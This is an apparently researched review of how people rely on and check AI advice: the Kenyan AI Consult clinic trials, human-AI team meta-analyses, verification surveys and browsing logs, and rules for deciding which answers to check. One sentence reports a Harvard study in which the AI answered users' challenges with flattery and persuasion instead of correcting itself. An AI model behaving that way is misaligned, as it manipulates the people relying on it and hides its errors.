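Expertise therefore affects both h and d. Beginners start from a lower level, so correct advice can help them more, but they are also less able to spot errors. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people reading X-rays first decided alone and then saw the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 points across all readers and by 13.0 among students. Wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points across all readers and by 9.6 among students.

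Results like these make it possible to estimate how accurate an assistant must be to help on average. If right advice raises users' accuracy by G points and wrong advice lowers it by L points, the assistant helps when its own accuracy is above L/(G + L).

| Users and task | Gain from right advice | Loss from wrong advice | Accuracy the assistant needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, all readers (*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*) | 13.4 | 4.8 | 26% |
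| Reasoning puzzles (Shaw and Nave) | 25.2 | 14.3 | 36% |
| X-rays, students only | 13.0 | 9.6 | 42% |
| Skin conditions, lay people (Columbia DBMI) | 13 | 21 | 62% |
| Exam questions, medical students (Teng and colleagues) | 2 | 12 | 86% |

An assistant that was right nine times in ten would pass all of these thresholds if people responded to it as they did in the experiments. But people who rarely see an error may follow advice more readily. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) acknowledges this limitation of its experiments, in which the AI was almost always wrong. Nobody had tested whether people give up their doubts as much when the advice is usually right.

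### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Three studies of a tool called AI Consult provide different evidence, because the tool's errors arose naturally. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, built it on GPT-4o. Most patients there see clinical officers, who are not physicians but diagnose and prescribe independently after a three-year course. The tool reads the notes the clinician has written so far and suggests changes, whereas the chatbots in the experiments answered first.

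For a second opinion of this kind, the clinician's decision stands unless the tool changes it. If the clinician alone is right in a share h of cases, and the tool corrects a share y of the wrong decisions but makes a share x of the right ones wrong, final accuracy is h(1 − x) + (1 − h)y. A clinician who is right 80% of the time benefits if y is more than four times x, because they make four times as many right decisions as wrong ones. One who is right half of the time benefits if y is greater than x.

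*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers the first version of the assistant, which clinicians used by pressing a button. Physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and judged that the assistant had given potentially harmful advice in 115 (7.8%). In 67 of those cases, the advice appeared at least partly in the final notes. Nearly twice as many notes, 118, became safer. The abstract describes the risk in all 118 as fully mitigated, but the results section counts 67 as fully mitigated and 51 as partly mitigated. Follow-up reviews found no harm to patients from the advice.

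Missed opportunities were more common than either. In 362 cases, clinicians kept a potentially harmful plan even though the assistant had given helpful guidance. The researchers calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of harmful advice but only 22% of beneficial advice. The 22% appears to be a share of all notes with a safety concern. Counting only the notes where the assistant offered help raises it to about 25%, still far below 58%.

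Clinicians' apparent preference for bad advice over good may partly reflect a reluctance to edit their notes, which they left unchanged in 62% of all records. Most of the cases with major safety concerns involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment that the clinician had already written down. A clinician could "adopt" this kind of harmful advice, or ignore helpful advice, by changing nothing. The study also had no comparison group, so there is no way to tell what the clinicians would have done without the tool.

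*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a new version of the tool that ran in the background and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opened a message that clinicians had to acknowledge, though they could still keep their decision. Penda gave the tool to a random half of its clinicians, and the study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

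The tool prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14. Together with the percentages, these figures imply that clinicians without the tool made a diagnostic error in about 35% of visits and a treatment error in about 57%, as judged by the raters. These high rates left much room for improvement. However, two physician raters who judged the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error.

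In the first month, treatment errors fell by only about 4% with the tool, which could have been chance. Clinicians with the tool left a red signal unresolved in 35–40% of visits, about as often as those who could not see the signals. Penda then coached clinicians individually and showed them how they compared with their colleagues, and that share fell to 20%. The 13% reduction therefore reflects the tool and the coaching together. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

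The strongest test of the effect on patients is a 2026 randomized trial by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports that 103 clinical officers were assigned to work with or without the AI tool, and 9,691 patients were enrolled. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. Clinicians with the tool saw a different mix of patients from those without it. At one clinic, for instance, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and only 24 saw one without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore found no significant effect, though a modest benefit remains possible.

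Reviewers examined 2,000 of the clinicians' notes and more often judged the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the record to be good when the clinician had the tool. This is encouraging, but the reviewers saw only the notes, and a clinician who writes down more can seem more skilled as a result. The control group may also have learned from earlier versions of the tool, which Penda's clinics had used since February 2024. That would have made the difference between the groups smaller.

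Reviewers also examined 1,000 of the red alerts and rated the advice in 918 of them as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 195 alerts fully and 573 partly, and ignored 232. The reviewers considered 716 of the 1,000 responses clinically unjustified. Since only 232 alerts were ignored, at least 484 of the unjustified responses came from clinicians who had followed the advice to some extent. Most of the advice was good, so many of these clinicians had presumably left out something they should have done. In these clinics, underreliance was a bigger problem than overreliance.

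### Why the clinics and the experiments disagree

In the experiments, people followed wrong advice, while in the Kenyan studies, clinicians ignored good advice but, on balance, wrote better notes. Several differences between the studies could explain this contrast.

| Study | Source of the errors | Share of advice that was wrong | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Planted | Half, in one group | Error-free advice | Scores on written cases |
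| Teng and colleagues | Planted | All, in one group | No explanation | Exam answers |
| Shaw and Nave | Planted | About half | No chatbot | Puzzle answers |
| Kenyan audit, 2024 | Natural | 7.8% potentially harmful | None | Safety of final notes |
| Korom and colleagues | Natural | Not measured in the trial | No tool | Physicians' ratings of notes |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Natural | 4.2% of red alerts at least somewhat unsafe | No tool | Treatment failure and ratings of notes |

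Researchers who plant errors usually make them plausible and important, because an obvious or trivial error would reveal little about the user. Natural errors vary more. In the Kenyan audit, the assistant once read "FGC", an abbreviation for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision", which a clinician would notice at once. It also flagged a blood oxygen level as abnormal when it was normal at Nairobi's altitude. Other natural errors are as convincing as planted ones, but an experiment that contains only convincing errors will probably give a lower detection rate than ordinary work. However, people in an experiment, unlike busy clinicians, often expect some kind of test, which may raise the detection rate.

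Error frequency explains more of the contrast. An experiment needs many wrong outputs to measure detection precisely, so the assistant looks worse than it would in use. Shaw and Nave's participants solved about 51% of the puzzles with a chatbot that was wrong half the time. If they had behaved the same way with one that was wrong 8% of the time, they would have solved about 68%. The formula can use the detection rate from such an experiment, but it needs an error rate from the office's own audit.

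An assistant's effect on decisions also depends on how good those decisions would otherwise have been. In Qazi and colleagues' trial, physicians with error-free advice named the right diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, so errors in the advice could make many correct diagnoses wrong. The Kenyan reviewers found safety concerns in 37% of the notes that clinicians had written before consulting the tool, so there were many mistakes for it to correct. Clinicians who ignored the tool used their own plans.

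Advice also affects some outcomes more directly than others. A wrong recommendation can immediately lower the score on a written case. But a patient with a mild infection will usually recover even if the treatment is imperfect, and one with a serious illness may deteriorate despite good care. With a failure rate of about 2%, a tool that prevented a tenth of failures would spare only two patients in a thousand, too few for a trial of this size to detect. Agweyu and colleagues note that detecting modest differences in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. Better notes without a measurable change in recovery are therefore consistent with either a small benefit to patients or none.

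### Whether people and assistants do better together

The best-known meta-analysis on this question, by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), combined the results of 106 experiments, mostly with older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

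Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI and found a similar pattern in an almost entirely different set of studies. Their October 2026 analysis includes 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53, but fell 0.35 short of whichever performed better alone, the person or the AI. An assistant can therefore improve a person's decisions and still make better ones on its own.

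The formula shows that this happens because a strong assistant leaves users few errors to catch and many right answers they could wrongly reject. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that in the 2024 results, when the AI was the stronger partner, people and AI together fell 0.54 short of the AI alone. The paper also cites a radiology study by Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions did not improve average performance because radiologists gave them too little weight.

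When the person was the stronger partner, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46. The worked example points the other way: with an assistant that is right 60% of the time, the user's accuracy drops from 80% to 65%, and the user would have to notice 64% of the errors to break even. The most likely explanation is that people who know more than the assistant catch far more of its mistakes than the example's 16%. A detection rate measured on beginners, or on unfamiliar material, should not go into the formula for experts.

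The average also hides large differences between tasks and periods. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found losses in decision tasks but gains in creating content, and no overall effect among the studies from 2022 and 2023. Some individual experiments also show clear gains in decisions. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model diagnosed more accurately than unaided students or the model alone.

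The losses may partly reflect how people and AI interact. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) notes that using statistics to combine independent human and AI judgments often gives better results than either alone. It also raises the question of whether people would do better if experiments gave them feedback on the outcomes of their decisions. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, and people gained more from AI that explained its answers. Both findings are correlations, and studies that divided the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

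AI agents selected the papers and extracted the figures for the 2026 analysis, which is an unusual limitation. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, though a second AI model from a different family largely agreed with the first. The comparison with AI alone also uses only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI without a person. Likewise, an office that only compares staff who use the assistant with staff who don't will learn whether the assistant helps, but not whether the staff's checking improves on the assistant's unchecked output.

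## How much people check without being told to

Most users say they check AI answers at least sometimes, but in browsing logs, people rarely open the sources behind an AI summary. In an experiment that recorded the pages people visited, many checked every answer and many others checked none. Participants checked wrong answers no more than right ones.

### What people say they do

*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey of 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, conducted in December 2024 and January 2025. Among the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always verify the output, 51% sometimes and 11% never. Those who sometimes checked did so when a mistake would matter, when they could not judge the answer from their own knowledge, or when the answer looked odd.

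These figures probably overstate the amount of checking. The researchers recruited through their university, LinkedIn and email, and the survey showed participants a hallucination, which reduced some participants' trust. Some who said they always verify also admitted relying on AI-written summaries without checking them.

In May 2025, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues asked a sample matched to the US population an open question, reported in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026). Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, 75% said they check at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Only 13% said they always check, about a third of the share in the German and Swiss survey. One person wrote, "I always check if I'm not sure," so even "always" can have exceptions.

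Only a quarter of the 890 people said they compared the output with another source. Others may have done so without mentioning it, but some said they read the answer for tone or for anything that seemed wrong, which tests only how convincing it sounds.

Surveys of workers suggest less checking. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it, and an EY survey, in which only 27% of users in Germany regularly verified AI content. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI Slop Survey* (2026) reports on a poll by Resume Now, which offers an AI résumé builder, in which 35% of more than 1,000 US workers said they review output rarely or only occasionally. The surveys' wording differs, and "review" could mean anything from a glance to a full comparison with the sources. A manager who asks staff whether they check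 will have the same problem interpreting their answers.

In *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (2026), 73 of roughly 990 respondents complained about colleagues sending AI output they had not reviewed. One described polished drafts whose confident tone "hides that nobody has checked the specifics." But recipients often infer a lack of review from stock phrases and formatting, so they may wrongly suspect a careful sender and miss a careless one who writes well.

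### What browsing and chat logs show

The best-known log data come from web searches. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* draws on the browsing of 900 US adults who agreed to share it. The data set covers 68,879 searches in a month, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*. Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic* quotes Pew's finding that people clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without a summary.

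The 1% figure measures how often people open a cited source that is one click away. It doesn't measure how often they check answers used for decisions at work, because most searches are casual and many need no check. The drop from 15% to 8% is also hard to interpret, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of query, and people may have been less likely to click after those queries anyway.

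Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used an automated classifier to look for 11 behaviors, including checking facts, in 9,830 conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, from one week in January 2026. About 12% of the conversations produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave more instructions in those conversations, with the share who clarified their goal 14.7 percentage points higher than in other conversations. But the share who checked facts was 3.7 points lower, and the share who pointed out missing context was 5.2 points lower.

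Anthropic suggests that people may question a product less when it looks finished, but it also gives less worrying explanations: factual precision matters less in a web page layout than in a legal analysis, and users may test a program by running it. The classifier covers only what people type into the chat, so it can't detect a user checking the original file in another window. The logs therefore don't measure how much people check overall, and the comparison between artifacts and other answers holds only if people check both equally outside the chat.

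Anthropic also found that users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning in conversations where they built on earlier answers. The company advises people to keep the conversation going, but part of this link exists simply because a user has to send another message to question an answer.

### An experiment that recorded every page

*The Decision to Verify* (May 2026) provides much more detailed evidence. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot's answers were right for three questions, chosen at random for each participant, and wrong for the other three. Participants could click a button to open a Google search or use any other source. With their consent, a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

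The researchers wrote most of the questions themselves, looking for ones that real chatbots get wrong. One asked which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The right answer was the Champawat tigress, but the chatbot answered the *Anopheles* mosquito.

On a typical question, about 62% of participants opened at least one page outside the chatbot. This is far more than the search data would suggest, but several features of the study raised the figure. The search button sat beside the question, participants knew the extension was recording them, and most people who started the survey left when they learned they had to install it. Glancing at a page of search results also counted as opening a page. The researchers excluded anyone who agreed with the chatbot on all six questions and finished in under five minutes. These people may have been careless participants, but users who accept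 everything would behave the same way.

The pattern of checking is more informative than the total. The table compares what participants later wrote about their habits with the log of pages, excluding AI tools and AI summaries.

| | Described by participants | Recorded in the log |
|---|---|---|
| Checked every time | 33 (17%) | 82 (41%) |
| Checked some of the time | 115 (58%) | 54 (27%) |
| Did not check | 51 (26%), who mentioned no checking | 63 (32%) |

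Most people said they checked selectively, but in the log most had checked either all six answers or none. These findings are partly compatible, because all the questions were obscure and a person who checks only difficult answers might reasonably have checked them all. Still, in the researchers' statistical model, the likelihood of checking was almost the same for every question. By a standard calculation from the model's figures, differences between people accounted for about 90% of the variation that its measured factors did not explain.

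Trust in chatbots predicted checking better than any other factor the researchers measured. Participants with more trust were less likely to open other pages, especially non-AI ones, and more likely to send the same chatbot another message. Asking the same chatbot is a weak check. In a Harvard study described by Axios, when consultants challenged AI output they believed was wrong, the system often responded with flattery and other persuasion instead of a correction.

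The paper treats this trust as something participants had before the task, but they answered the questionnaire afterward. Someone who had just found three mistakes in the chatbot's answers would probably report less trust, so some of the correlation may exist because checking lowered trust. The questions were about chatbots in general, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Participants were as likely to open a non-AI page when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, and the chatbot's tone made no significant difference. They searched the web more when they thought a question was too hard for a chatbot. But that belief also led them to reject both right and wrong answers, and on balance it slightly lowered their accuracy.

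Participants who scored higher on "chatbot literacy", a measure of self-reported understanding of terms such as "hallucination" and "token", did not check significantly more than others, but they were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. Knowing how these systems work may therefore help people interpret what they find without making them check more often.

### What the experiment says about sources and warmth

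People who consulted additional AI sources, such as another chatbot or Google's AI summary, answered more questions correctly, while those who visited more ordinary web pages did not. The paper suggests that checking with other AI tools could be an alternative to web search, but its data give only limited support for this.

The researchers separated how much each person used AI sources on average from how much more or less than that they used them on a given question. Only the person's average use predicted accuracy. People did no better on questions where they opened more AI pages than usual, as they should have if opening those pages had helped directly. People who consult several AI tools may simply be more diligent or better at this kind of question. That explanation isn't certain, because people may open more pages when they are struggling, which would hide a real benefit.

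The link between AI sources and accuracy was also statistically significant only when the chatbot was right. A second AI source may have reassured people about a correct answer more than it helped them catch a wrong one, though the estimates are too imprecise to be sure.

The study was a hard test of web search because the researchers took each question's wrong options from common misleading search results. A participant who searched for confirmation of the chatbot's mistake could easily find it. The result therefore doesn't show that searching is useless for ordinary questions, let alone for a coastguard file with an authoritative answer on page 41. The study also didn't measure how well people searched, because the extension recorded which pages they visited but not what they read. Participants rarely checked in the most direct way, by following links the chatbot supplied, and these made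 up only about 1% of the non-AI pages they visited.

Half the participants used a warm chatbot, which gave the same facts as the other version but opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to continue. When the chatbot was wrong, the warm version roughly doubled the odds that participants agreed with it, other things being equal. The paper concludes that warmth increases overreliance without people noticing, since only seven participants mentioned it.

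The conclusion that warmth is especially dangerous when the chatbot is wrong is stronger than the evidence for it. Warmth raised agreement with right answers by almost as much as with wrong ones, though the increase for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth had no significant effect on agreement across all answers combined, or on people's accuracy. A small general increase in agreement would explain the data at least as well. An office choosing between two otherwise equal assistants might still prefer the neutral one.

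### Whether people's reasons for checking work

The reasons people gave in the surveys sound sensible, but the behavioral evidence for them is poor.

People most often check an answer because it looks odd. In the survey by Kelley and colleagues, 11% of people volunteered that they check when a result looks suspicious or contradicts what they know. Among participants in the German and Swiss survey who had met hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them by their poor quality. Suspicion works on clumsy errors, but the plausible errors used in the experiment prompted no extra checking. Kelley and colleagues warn that users who rely on suspicion may not check when errors are hard to spot.

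People can also go wrong by relying on their own knowledge. In the experiment, people who considered themselves more familiar with a topic agreed with the chatbot more often when it was wrong, and they answered those questions less accurately. Most rated their familiarity very low, at about 2 on a seven-point scale, so the finding applies to people with a little knowledge, not to experts. Such limited knowledge is common at work, for example when an officer who has handled many cargo files meets an unfamiliar class of chemical.

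The evidence that people check more when the stakes are high comes mainly from their own accounts. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people handle AI errors and found none that compared a high-risk subject with a low-risk one, for example by giving the same people medical questions and trivia and measuring whether they checked the medical answers more. Stakes probably make some difference, but its size is unknown, so an office should not count on it.

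### Why people skip the check

The simplest explanation is that checking takes time, and people use an assistant to save time. One person told Kelley and colleagues, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step." Checking everything is also often unrealistic. *The Decision to Verify* cites a study in which 88% of the statements in information-seeking conversations with a chatbot contained something worth checking.

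Blanchard and colleagues conclude that features that make checking easier, such as source citations, are among the more reliable ways to reduce reliance on wrong answers. But the click data suggest that ease is not enough. Opening a link takes almost no effort, yet people opened one in only 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary. Reading the linked page takes more effort, and a person who sees no reason to doubt the answer has little incentive to do it.

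Fluent writing may remove that reason for doubt. The best evidence comes from experiments that compare different versions of the same answer. Blanchard and colleagues describe one by Kim and colleagues. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers and ask fewer follow-up questions, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong answers. An explanation may make an answer feel complete without making it easier to test. Anthropic's data on artifacts fit this pattern but add little evidence because they have too many other possible explanations.

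A run of correct answers probably reduces checking as well. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents reported checking at first and then becoming more trusting with use, and others said much the same. Checking less can be reasonable when a tool is reliable, but users tend to overestimate reliability because they count the errors they miss as correct answers. Suppose an assistant is wrong in 10% of its answers and a user notices 16% of those errors, as in the earlier example. The user will see a mistake in about one answer in 60 and may conclude that the assistant is more than 98% reliable. Someone who stops checking will see even fewer mistakes and become more confident.

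*The Decision to Verify* is not a good test of this explanation. Participants saw only six answers, half of them wrong, and whether the first one was right did not significantly affect how much they checked afterwards. A proper test would follow the same users for weeks as they worked with an assistant that is usually right. Even visible errors do not always lower trust. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 49% of participants said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, while 31% reported losing a significant amount.

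### When the assistant carries an organization's name

Many people use AI assistants that an airline, a hospital or their own employer offers as its official tool. Blanchard and colleagues call these systems organization-backed advisors and ask whether the organization's name makes people less likely to check the answers. Their June 2026 review separates three questions that many studies mix up: whether users suspect that an answer may be wrong, whether they check it, and whether they act on it.

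Researchers know rather little about checking. All 18 studies in the review's table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and only two examined suspicion. Most compared final decisions without directly measuring the steps that led to them. Few involved a real organization's assistant, and the review describes the effect of branding as understudied.

People may still check an assistant's answers less when an organization promotes it as reliable or already vetted, because this suggests that someone has already checked them. Some people trust general chatbots in a similar way. One participant told Ryser and colleagues, "I thought ChatGPT was reputable." A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about the airline's own rules may also think there is no better source. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its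 chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the same website.

One legal case cannot show how common this is, and the effect could be the opposite if people distrust the organization. For an employer, the more practical risk is that staff may take a tool's approval to mean that someone has verified its answers, when the approval may have covered only data security or cost.

### When nobody is watching for errors

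According to Axios, a March 2026 paper found that service workers fail to check AI output mainly because nobody is paying attention to the errors. The description matches Le and Kunz's *When humans stop thinking*, which reports six experiments with 1,370 people. Le and Kunz use "AI complacency" to mean knowingly leaving AI output unchecked, and they distinguish it from believing the AI is the better judge.

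In the first experiment, participants imagined working at a marketing agency and reviewed four AI-written posts for a clothing shop. Two posts matched the client's instructions. Of the other two, one said the shop was open around the clock, and one promised free shipping on every order, although the offer covered only orders over $50. Some participants read that they had to verify everything thoroughly, justify their decisions and submit the posts to a manager. The rest read that they only had to do a basic check and that no manager would look at the posts.

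People who felt less accountable for checking reported more complacency. Each additional point of complacency raised the odds of accepting one false post by about 75% and the other by about 60%, but had no clear relation to accepting the accurate posts. So the more vigilant participants caught more errors without rejecting noticeably more accurate posts.

The second experiment had 160 participants who worked in retail, more than a quarter of them with over ten years' experience. They reviewed an AI summary of customer feedback that falsely said customers had liked the color options. The results were similar, and neither work experience nor readiness to use AI made a significant difference to complacency.

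In another experiment, an AI-written refund request left out the customer's complaint about a missing charger. Feeling less accountable was clearly linked to complacency only when the refund procedure was complicated and participants also had several urgent tasks. In further experiments, complacency made people less willing to oversee the AI, especially when they shared the task with teammates. It also made them more likely to accept wrong output, but this effect was weaker when they had to answer for the result instead of for following the procedure.

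The studies provide fair evidence that accountability matters, but they don't show that a lack of it is the main reason people skip checks. The analyses used how accountable participants felt, not which instructions they had received, so random assignment does not rule out the possibility that conscientious people both feel more accountable and check more carefully. In the first experiment, the instructions hardly changed felt accountability, which averaged 6.1 out of 7 in one group and 5.6 in the other. In the first three experiments, felt accountability and the other factors in the model together explained only about 6% to 15% of the variation in complacency. Participants were also imagining a manager. A real one might have more influence, at least until staff learned how often the manager actually checked their work.

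### Whether professional habits carry over

Lawyers must cite real cases, journalists must quote what people actually said, and researchers must cite work that exists. If people in these professions automatically applied the same rules to AI answers, they would rarely publish material that AI had made up.

Courts in several countries have penalized lawyers for filing documents with citations that an AI had made up. Blanchard and colleagues cite a public database that listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by mid-May 2026. Axios gives two examples from writing about AI. A reporter who covered AI lost his job after publishing invented quotes in a story about an AI agent. The *New York Times* found several invented or misattributed quotes in *The Future of Truth*, a book on how AI reshapes reality.

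These cases show that professional habits can fail, but not how often they do. The database counts only failures that were discovered, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers checked properly or how many false citations went unnoticed. None of the studies above compared occupations on the same task, so there is no sound basis for ranking lawyers, nurses or police officers by how well they check.

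A plausible explanation for the failures is that people used to confirm that material was real in the course of gathering it. A lawyer who finds a case in a legal database knows that it exists and has to check only whether it supports the argument. A reporter who copies a quote from an interview recording knows that someone said it. When an assistant supplies the citation or quote, the user no longer gets that confirmation, and nothing on the finished page shows that it is missing.

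Some respondents told Kelley and colleagues that they check because they are responsible for the results, because an error might reach a client, or because company policy requires it. But one person whose employer required a check of every response described using another tool for "the responses that seem suspect."

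## Choosing which answers to check

Few offices have time to check everything an assistant produces, and people left to themselves choose poorly which answers to check. In the experiment that recorded every page participants opened, they checked wrong answers no more often than right ones. A better rule is to check an answer when the loss the check is expected to prevent exceeds the cost of checking.

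### When a check is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the answer is wrong, s the chance that a check would reveal the error, L the loss if the error stands, and c the cost of the check. A check prevents the loss only if the answer is wrong and the check reveals it, so it is worthwhile when:

p·s·L > c

Suppose an answer has a 3% chance of being wrong, and a check costs £10 in staff time and would reveal 80% of errors. If a mistake would cost £2,000, the check prevents an expected loss of 0.03 × 0.8 × £2,000 = £48, so it is worth making. If a mistake would cost only £200, the check prevents an expected loss of £4.80 and isn't worth making. The break-even loss is £10 / (0.03 × 0.8), or about £417. If a warning sign raised the chance of error to 15%, checking would be worthwhile even for a £200 mistake, because it would prevent an expected loss of £24.

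An office can take p from its own audit, ideally with a separate figure for each kind of question. s depends on both the check and the error. Opening the cited page will usually reveal a misread source but not an omission, and rereading the answer reveals very little. L is often the hardest to estimate, but a rough figure is enough when p·s·L is many times larger or smaller than c. Setting L in advance for each type of decision is better than relying on reviewers to take more care with important cases, because people don't necessarily catch more errors when more is at stake.

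A check can also do harm if the reviewer rejects a right answer. If u is the false rejection rate and R the cost of rejecting a right answer, the full rule is:

p·s·L > c + (1 − p)·u·R

If u is 5% and R is £1,000, which might be the cost of sending an inspection team to a harmless ship, false rejections add about £48.50 to the cost of each check. The £2,000 answer is then no longer worth checking, unless the reviewer takes a cheap second look before rejecting any answer.

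### How informative a warning sign must be

To raise p from 3% to 15%, a sign has to be nearly six times as common on wrong answers as on right ones. Suppose it appears on 57% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The table shows what happens to 10,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, when each mistake costs £200.

| | Answers | Wrong answers | Chance of being wrong | Cost of checking all | Loss prevented |
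|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the sign | 1,141 | 171 | 15% | £11,410 | £27,360 |
| Without the sign | 8,859 | 129 | 1.5% | £88,590 | £20,640 |

At this cost per mistake, the office should check only the answers with the sign, even though that leaves 129 errors unexamined. If a mistake cost £2,000, checking the other answers would also pay for itself.

### The assistant's stated confidence

The easiest sign to get is the assistant's own confidence, which a user can ask for as a percentage. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were underconfident on easy questions and most overconfident on hard ones. When asked to predict a person's age at death to within a year, the hardest version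 of one task, they stated 34% confidence when the true chance of being right was about 10%.

An office that keeps records can correct for overconfidence. If an audit shows that 12% of the answers given at 95% confidence are wrong, the office should set p at 0.12 for those answers, not 0.05. But calibration alone does not make confidence useful for choosing which answers to check. An assistant that is right 97% of the time and states 97% confidence in every answer is calibrated, but the office can't use that confidence to tell which answers are wrong.

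Some recent models do better than that. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and states 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester. Gemini was right on 82.7% of the questions, and it would have scored about 0.143 if it had stated that figure every time, so its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

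That result may make the models look better than they are, because a quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as one about the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Recognizing such a question is probably easier than spotting a mistake in an ordinary answer. Five of the 15 models scored worse than the honest guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was one of Google's newest, so an office can't assume that an upgrade will bring better-calibrated confidence.

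AI models' overconfidence on very hard questions has fallen but remains large. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, a test of 2,500 expert-level questions, originally found calibration errors above 80 percentage points. Of the six most accurate entries on its leaderboard, five have reported calibration errors, ranging from 20 to 51 points.

A model can also signal doubt by declining to answer, but models differ greatly in how often they do so. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 answers 79% of the benchmark's factual questions correctly and has a net score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Fable therefore gets about 12% wrong and leaves about 9% without a full answer, so more than half of its failures look like ordinary answers. When Gemini 4 Argon lacks the right answer, it gives a wrong one only 4% of the time, so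 the fact that it answered is better evidence that the answer is right.

### Disagreement between answers

Another way to estimate p is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. If they differ, that is a useful warning of a possible error, but consistent answers are only weak evidence that the assistant is right.

*Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this by asking small open models each question about financial reports eight more times. One of them, Qwen3-8B, got about 30% of the questions wrong. Its answers were unanimous on 82% of all questions, and unanimous but wrong on 19%. These figures imply that about 62% of its non-unanimous answers were wrong, twice the overall rate, while the error rate for unanimous answers was about 23%, only 7 percentage points below the overall rate.

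Agreement can be an even weaker sign that an answer is correct when the model is more capable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyzed 265,000 answers that 53 people on a graduate computing course had collected, with 50 attempts at each question. On difficult science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's attempts agreed in 77% of cases. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases, compared with 52% of all cases, so strong agreement hardly changed the odds of an error. GPT-4.1 is an old model, and these questions were hard for it, so the 48% figure doesn't apply to routine office work.

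Newer models make fewer mistakes but tend to repeat them. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) asked models 1,037 questions from US law school admission tests, five times each. Leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89–95% of the questions, and when they were wrong, they typically chose the same wrong option every time. Taking the majority answer corrected GPT-5 on only 18 questions.

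Reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, seems to be part of the cause. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on and off, changing nothing else. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same question more likely to match. On one set of math problems, the larger model's chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often, so it is still worth using, but asking the same question repeatedly reveals a smaller share of the errors that remain.

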